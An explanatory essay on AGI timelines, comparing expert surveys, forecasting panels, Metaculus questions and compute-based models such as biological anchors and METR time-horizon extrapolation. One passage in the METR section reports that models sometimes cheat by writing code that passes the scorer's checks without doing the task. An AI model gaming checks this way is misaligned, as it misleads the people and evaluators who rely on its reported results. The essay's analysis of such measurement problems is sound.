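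Reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take some teams more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* likewise reports that human code review had become the constraint by the middle of the year. Anthropic could review less, but then it would know less about what its agents were building.

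If agents needed less supervision, experiments would probably become the next bottleneck. Fixed compute limits what extra copies of a model can achieve, just as it limits extra human researchers, because both have to wait for training runs. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, creating something close to a natural experiment. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allotted to Astra fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. Researchers seem to have had plenty of other experiments waiting, which suggests that they were limited more by chips than by ideas. The figures don't show whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

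### What top researchers would be worth

As long as people still choose the problems, agents could make the best researchers much more valuable. Suppose one researcher picks projects that succeed 10% of the time and another picks projects that succeed 5% of the time. If each can run ten projects a year, the better one averages one success a year and the other averages one every two years. If agents let each of them run 1,000 a year, they average 100 and 50 successes. A company with enough compute for all those projects should be willing to pay far more for the better researcher than before.

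Anthropic's hiring fits this account. Junior staff made up 27% of its technical hires in January 2025 and 9% in June 2026, and the company now puts more weight on independence and judgement. But it was also growing quickly and reorganising, so AI may not be the only cause. In one future Anthropic has outlined, according to The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people keep control of the direction. Those 100 people would matter a great deal, but it's less clear where their successors would come from if companies stopped hiring beginners.

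Human talent would matter much less once a model chose projects better than the best researcher. In the example, if a model's projects succeeded 15% of the time, the difference between researchers with 5% and 10% success rates would be irrelevant, and a laboratory could run another copy of the model instead of competing for a famous researcher. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though humans would still supervise it. Kirgis and colleagues' results make that goal look ambitious, but the models they tested were not the strongest available even at the time.

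Top researchers could therefore become more valuable for a few years and then suddenly lose most of that value. That would be a problem for a company that had promised them large pay packages over four or six years, unless their work in the meantime had put it ahead of its competitors.

Catching up by hiring would also become harder. Meta could recruit people from OpenAI, who brought what they knew with them, but it couldn't hire a rival's unreleased model. A laboratory can also sell a model while limiting its ability to do research. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If models come to do most of the research, that work will be concentrated wherever the best models and the most chips are, and less of what one laboratory learns will reach the others through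 people changing jobs.

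## When do surveyed researchers and forecasting panels expect AGI?

Nobody can yet say how much AI will speed up its own development, so people who want a date for AGI often ask experts. The answer depends a good deal on which experts they ask. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the founding workshop, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years" and 50 for "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports those votes alongside its own poll, in which the median answer was 2040.

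### Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012 to 2013

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked people by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used the same term for a much harder standard that covers every task, so the dates from the two polls are not directly comparable.

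| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median is eight to ten years earlier than the median in three of the four groups. People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers and expected HLMI soonest. They were also the most willing to reply, which isn't surprising because they had chosen to attend meetings about building AGI that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors are closer to what most people mean by "AI experts", but only 29 of them answered.

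The median respondent gave 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. These figures leave out anyone who ticked "never". Only seven people did so for the 50% date, so excluding them hardly affects it, but 28 did for the 90% date. If Müller and Bostrom had counted "never" as a very late year, the 90% date would have been later than 2075.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It avoids Müller and Bostrom's main problem by inviting everyone it can reach who published in leading AI venues the year before. The earlier surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, and AI Impacts added four more venues in 2023, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000.

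People with strong opinions about AGI might still be more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against this. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts sends reminders and pays respondents about $50. It also checks how people interpret the questions by having them talk aloud as they answer.

Respondents are randomly assigned to a topic, either HLMI or full automation of labour (FAOL), and to one of two question formats. Half of the HLMI group estimate how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

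Researchers' forecasts of HLMI depend on how the question is asked, which suggests that they don't have a settled view. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. When asked for a year, the median respondent expected even odds of HLMI in 20 years. When respondents were asked for the probability in 20 years, the median answer was only 30%, and it didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues found a similar difference after pooling the answers, with even odds after 17 years by the first method and after 34 by the second. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a gap in the same direction.

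So the difference can't be random sampling error, but nobody knows which way of asking better captures what researchers believe, or whether they have a definite belief at all. AI Impacts uses both sets of answers, so its headline date is a kind of compromise between them.

To combine the answers, AI Impacts needs a probability for every year, not just three points from each person. It fits each person's points with a gamma distribution, a smooth, lopsided curve whose height t years after the survey is proportional to

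t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

The number k sets the curve's shape, and θ (theta) sets how far it stretches into the future. The median answers in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A curve with k at 1.5 and θ at 17 fits them closely, giving 5, 20 and 53 years.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed, so these errors seem to matter little in a large sample.

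The last step is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

### The dates so far

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

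(Some sources give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.)

Müller and Bostrom mention an old complaint that AI predictions tend to put the breakthrough about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. Their own median was 27 years away. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern. They put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, about 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 by the end of 2024, so the expected wait shrank by 27 years in about eight years.

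Most of that change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and the HLMI date moved by 13 years. AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023, but the newly included researchers had similar opinions to the others, so the wider invitation doesn't explain the shift.

It's less clear why researchers changed their minds. The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and 32 of these questions were the same in both years. The predicted dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. If researchers had moved their HLMI dates because they had rethought what machines would soon be able to do, the task dates would probably have moved more. They may have changed their minds about the hardest tasks, which decide when HLMI arrives, or ChatGPT may have changed their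 general impression of the field.

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before AI agents wrote most of the code at any leading laboratory. The 2042 forecast is therefore not a reliable guide to what researchers think now. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or 10%, compared with 15% the year before. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

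Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. This may make the dates too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from the leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would lead to explosive growth. The sample is small, and explosive growth is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, but opinions on the two are probably related. Company researchers also know more about unreleased models, although they have more incentive to believe in them.

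Another known bias works in the same direction. In 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to take part, and those who took part expected HLMI sooner.

In a newer and much smaller poll, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. About 22% said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years, more than a decade before the AI Impacts date.

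Some of the difference must come from the definition, which requires no physical work and sets no limit on cost. The sample was also tiny, and respondents could qualify with a preprint. Their answers are also rather odd in combination. Since 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% of respondents must think both that it needs one and that it is already here or will be within five years.

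### The gap between tasks and occupations

The latest survey puts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 56 years before full automation of labor (FAOL), although the two should arrive at about the same time. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave openly contradictory answers. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain a similar gap in the 2023 survey, but they noted that the two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions.

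The order of the questions seems especially important. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to think of one of the last occupations that machines would take over and say when that would happen. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace midwives until 2120 can't consistently say that they will replace everyone by 2050. The people who got the HLMI question weren't asked to do this first, and may have relied on a general impression of progress. If so, the FAOL answers could be more careful, even though they sound less plausible to most people who work on AI.

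The HLMI question also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question didn't, so respondents who feared a war or a ban on AI research could account for that risk only in their FAOL answers.

Averaging makes the gap look more precise than it is. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 and 2100 fall largely into two groups, one near zero and the other near 100%. The average of two such groups rises very slowly. In his reconstruction of the 2023 results, it reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but 80% only in 2843. If 3% of respondents switched groups, the average would change by almost three percentage points, which could move the 50% date by six years or more. This is probably why the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in a single year.

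But the gap is already in the raw 2023 answers, so averaging doesn't create it. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70.

Another set of answers from the 2023 survey gives some support to the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, these answers cover only areas that AI researchers work on, which leaves out occupations such as midwifery.

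AI Impacts could learn more by asking some people the HLMI question after the same warm-up, or by asking the same people both questions and inviting them to explain any difference. Until someone does this, anyone who quotes only one of the dates leaves out half of the result.

### How the analysis moves the date

Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cited the survey's 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date.

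He thinks the two questions are different wordings of one question, so he pooled their answers with equal weight. He also took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. With the same 2023 data, he got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, 26 years later than the well-known estimate of 2047.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
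| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His FAOL date is a few years earlier than the published 2116.)

A few extreme answers can move the mean much more than the median. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 90% for some year. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. A few optimists raise the mean for early years, when most people give low probabilities, and a few sceptics lower it for late years. The mean therefore gives a wider range of dates, and the median makes experts as a group look more certain than they are.

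Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, but is moderately confident about combining the questions. One could reasonably object that averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't make either of them right, and that it hides the most interesting thing in the data, which is that people give very different answers to what should be the same question.

His other recommendation, to show how much the experts disagree, is harder to dispute. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. A headline date makes this look like a consensus. The narrow band around the average in the published charts can add to that impression, but it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A larger sample would narrow the band even if the researchers disagreed just as much.

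### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's AGI forecasts from a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It also can't cost more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panelists could therefore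 ignore house wiring, which HLMI includes, and the machine doesn't have to be cheaper than a person. But a system that was excellent in every profession except one wouldn't count. (A footnote in the same post defines AGI more briefly, as beating the best human performance on most non-physical work, and doesn't mention cost.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and under the same assumption their median date was 2047.

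Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall probabilities are lower, at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by around 2057 or 2058, and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may have come from different people.

The panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than the probability that it would exist. The institute needs some way to resolve a question about a vague event, and the panel's judgement is a reasonable one. But it adds another uncertainty, because the panel might take years to agree about a system that already met the definition.

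An earlier LEAP question described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later say that each was closest to the truth. The average expert said 23% for the scenario with rapid progress. The institute's report at first wrongly presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from a blogger called titotal, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question is less prone to this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, not the share of panelists who will.

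LEAP's software forecasts suggest why its AGI dates are so late. The median expert expected that by 2030 an AI system would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. So the experts expect AI to do a programmer's day of work fairly reliably some twenty years before AGI. They may think programming is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check the results. And as with FAOL, the word "every" makes the date depend on whichever profession takes longest to automate.

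The panel hasn't yet given AGI dates often enough to show a trend, but it has twice rated how important AI will be by 2040, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

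### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Forecasters can change their answers at any time, so its predicted dates shift within days of relevant news, while AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey. Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, and both define it with a list of tests.

The easier question is about "weakly general AI". It requires one system that can do all of the following:

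- pass for human in a typed conversation, as in an old contest called the Loebner Prize;
- get at least 90% on a test of common sense in which the system works out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

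The harder question is about the first "general AI" system. To qualify, a system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it and can send images and sound. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Finally, it must control a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions.

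Neither question covers jobs, so a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace an accountant. Another system could replace most accountants without ever handling a model car. Developers can settle the questions by demonstrating that their system passes or by credibly stating that it would, but they have little commercial reason to do either for a 1984 Atari game or a plastic model Ferrari.

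In early 2022, Metaculus's median date for general AI was in the 2050s. It fell to around 2040 later that year and to the early 2030s after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. At the end of 2024 it was about 2031. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for general AI, from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800. The date for weakly general AI had been around 2026 or 2027 for much of 2023 and 2024.

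The Metaculus dates have moved later by a year or two, while the AI Impacts date has moved earlier. These changes happened at different times, so they don't show that the two groups disagree about recent progress. The researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, when the Metaculus date for general AI was still about 2031. Nobody has repeated the survey since, so it doesn't cover their reactions to 2025 and 2026. The two groups' dates were eleven years apart in December 2024, and much of that gap could come from the difference between passing four tests and doing every human task.

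Some of the delay in Metaculus's median forecast would have happened even if its forecasters had learned nothing new about AI. At the end of 2024 they gave general AI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Suppose they had put 10% on arrival before July 2026. Once that month came without general AI, 90 percentage points were left, and the new median was the date by which the old forecast reached 55% (10 + 45). If the old forecast rose by four points a year in the early 2030s, the median would move about 15 months later, which is roughly how far it did move.

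Each year that passes without high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should also push surveyed researchers' forecasts slightly later, so when they moved the date from 2060 to 2042, their views had shifted by more than 18 years.

Forecasters also had reasons to change their minds in 2025. Many people found GPT-5 less impressive than expected when OpenAI released it that August, and well-known researchers such as Andrej Karpathy said that AGI was a decade away. Other forecasters may have reconsidered the conditions and decided that the robot would take longer than the exams. Metaculus doesn't ask people why they changed a forecast, and the group of forecasters partly changed between 2024 and 2026, so there is no good way to tell how much each factor contributed.

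## What dates do models of AI progress give?

People who build models of AI progress write down their assumptions, so a critic can change one and see how far the predicted date moves. This makes a model easier to criticize than a survey, whose respondents don't have to explain the dates they choose. A model isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because the assumption that matters most may be a guess.

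### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the most influential model of the early 2020s. In a 2020 report, she estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI would raise the growth of world output from 2% to 3% a year to 20% to 30%. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck. She estimated how much compute the training would need, projected how much would be available each year, and looked for the year when there would be enough.

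Nobody knew how much compute was needed, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. For most of them, she started from the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network about as powerful. That amount depends on how long the network has to run before it gets feedback. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a company might have to run for years each time, so getting feedback the same number of times would take far more compute.

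A more extreme anchor was the total computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

On the supply side, she projected how much companies would spend, how fast compute would get cheaper and how fast algorithms would improve. Together these give effective compute, the amount of compute adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Her median date was about 2050.

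In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the model and found that Cotra was about right on spending and the price of compute. But she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's later data put the figure at 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

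Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3. At 3.6-fold growth a year, it would arrive after about 22 years, in 2042. At 10.7-fold growth it would take less than 12 years and arrive around the start of 2032. Correcting only the algorithmic figure would bring the wait down to 13 years, so nearly all of the difference comes from one number. (Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to slow down eventually.)

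Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate came mostly from a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't directly optimise for something nobody had built. But matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and algorithms have improved much faster on the hardest tasks.

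In 2023, Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. This change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures and got a date of about 2030.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she had adopted an easier milestone. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. She also decided that such a system wouldn't need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Her earlier belief that it would had been her main reason for expecting expensive training on long tasks.

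In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her January forecasts of AI's software ability at the end of the year "much too conservative" with ten months still to go. According to a summary of her January forecasts for Planned Obsolescence, she had also given a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research in 2026 and a 5% chance to AI that outperforms top human experts.

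People who disliked the biological anchors mostly attacked the stranger ones, such as evolution. These mattered little, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The blogger nostalgebraist made a better objection, that such an elaborate model can depend almost entirely on one or two numbers, mainly the falling price of compute but also algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values for such numbers instead of ranges, which made its results look more certain than they were.

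Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, distrusted the whole method, partly because he expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. So far, the improvements have mostly fitted the model's categories. Judging by current forecasts, he was right to expect AGI before 2050, though for a different reason from the one he gave.

Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. The method was useful for that in 2020, when many people thought AGI was too far off to discuss. But the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely, so even its limits may have been too late. Its 2050 date could still be right for the event Cotra originally defined, because a system could automate AI research in 2028 and still need twenty years to make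 the world economy grow ten times as fast.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

METR, the non-profit that measures AI capabilities, uses a method that needs no guess about brains. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

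Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR's 2025 study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were single steps that took software developers 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest were research problems meant to take an expert eight hours. This range let METR plot GPT-2, which could hardly write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. Models reach top scores on ordinary benchmarks too quickly for such a comparison.

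METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, using a test set with more long tasks, it found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates are closer to four months.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to reach it.

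| Doubling time | Time for 7.4 doublings | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 22 months | Late 2027 |
| Four months | 30 months | Mid-2028 |
| 207 days | 50 months | Spring 2030 |

These dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in February was 6 hours instead of 12, each date would be only one doubling later. But the doubling time may change. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small share, but after that it can't grow much faster than their overall budgets.

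The dates also depend on the success rate required, and employers often need better than 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Closing that gap takes another 3.4 doublings. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6, a working-year horizon at 80% success would arrive ten months later than in the table at the fastest pace and almost two years later at the slowest.

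METR also has few long tasks, because paying experts to spend days on each one is expensive. The upper end of its estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. In May 2026, it said its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. So nearly all of the range from 12 to 2,000 hours is beyond what anyone has measured with these tasks.

Models also sometimes cheat, for example by writing code that passes the scorer's checks without doing the job. Suppose a model completes 8 of 20 long tasks without cheating, cheats on 6 and fails the rest. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the evaluators leave those tasks out. The scoring choice can therefore determine whether the model's horizon is longer or shorter than these tasks. Such choices affected METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's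 GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

The largest uncertainty may be how well the test tasks represent real work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons seem to be about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If both ratios applied to Opus 4.6, its horizon would have been 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on typical company work. If horizons then doubled every four months, they would reach a working year in early 2027 on the easily checked tasks and around the end of 2028 on typical company work.

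### What a year-long horizon would mean

Even an AI with a reliable year-long horizon wouldn't be AGI under most definitions. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can score. A year of an engineer's actual work includes finding out what her colleagues want, dropping projects that no longer make sense, and learning things that make her better at the job the next year. The tasks also come mainly from software, so success on them wouldn't show that the system could run a school or care for a patient, and physical work would remain untested. Second Thoughts complains that many people took the 2025 study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Its view at the time was that the results were mainly evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

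However, AI might transform research before its horizon reaches a year. Astral Codex Ten points out that most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. A series of employees who each stay for six months can build something large if they leave good notes.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated when AI would be able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, the point at which AI research might start to speed up substantially. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 170 days, that would take four years, until 2029. The post gives this date with little confidence, because growth in compute may slow before then, while task length might start to grow faster than exponentially as models become more general.

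### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model that speedup directly. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding at a leading company early in 2027, with superintelligence following within the year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, the authors' medians were later than the scenario's dates, though many of them still thought 2027 or 2028 the most likely single year.

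The group uses several milestones in place of "AGI":

- An automated coder (AC) is good enough that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

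TED-AI is the milestone closest to what most people mean by AGI. An automated coder falls well short of that, so headlines that give the coder date as the date of AGI make the forecast sound earlier than it is.

The group's current model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results), and then an intelligence explosion may follow. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a company can run, so adding coders helps less and less when chips are scarce. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. What it learns makes its algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and so improves the next AI system's coding and research taste.

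Every later step in the model depends on how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The forecasters originally estimated this from METR's time horizon, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) they admit to "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

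The forecast date for an automated coder depends more on the current uplift than on the uplift it would need. If it needed an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it would arrive less than four months later. Starting from a current uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029, while starting from 4 gives September 2027. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought its study was biased downward because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated about 4.

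The doubling time is also hard to estimate. Results from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one of the models was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. They argue that the rise wouldn't be so steep if employees always exaggerated by the same amount. That's reasonable, but employees might exaggerate more as excitement about its products grows within the company.

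### Criticism and revisions

In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later criticised LEAP's wording, published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. One complaint was about its use of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The horizon then grows from 12 hours to a working year in about 22 months, instead of the 30 it would take if every doubling took four months, and becomes infinite after 40 months. Starting at 12 seconds would also give an infinite horizon after 40 months. A modeller who assumes this kind of curve has therefore determined much of the answer before considering how good current AI systems are.

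One argument for a superexponential curve is that a person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, so later doublings might need fewer new skills than early ones. But a few years of data fit both an ordinary exponential and a superexponential. Nostalgebraist argued that readers who didn't already expect an intelligence explosion had little reason to be persuaded by the model.

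Lifland and Kokotajlo discussed the critique with titotal and corrected several mistakes. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* gives Lifland's April 2025 median for AGI as 2031. In July 2025, after the corrections, he moved it to 2033. He had already put full coding automation at 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 given by the two versions of the model, because he thought the model might be missing something.

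The rebuilt model of December 2025 also gave later dates. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, reports central dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He had thought the original scenario was close to fortune-telling, and he welcomed the new version for showing how uncertain the dates are. Kokotajlo's median was earlier than the model's central date, and Lifland's was later.

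| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2026 both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, as AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported. Part of this came from faster growth in METR's measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. Another part came from a new opinion about what an automated coder's job requires. The update lowered the requirement from a three-year horizon at 80% success to a one-year horizon, which alone brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

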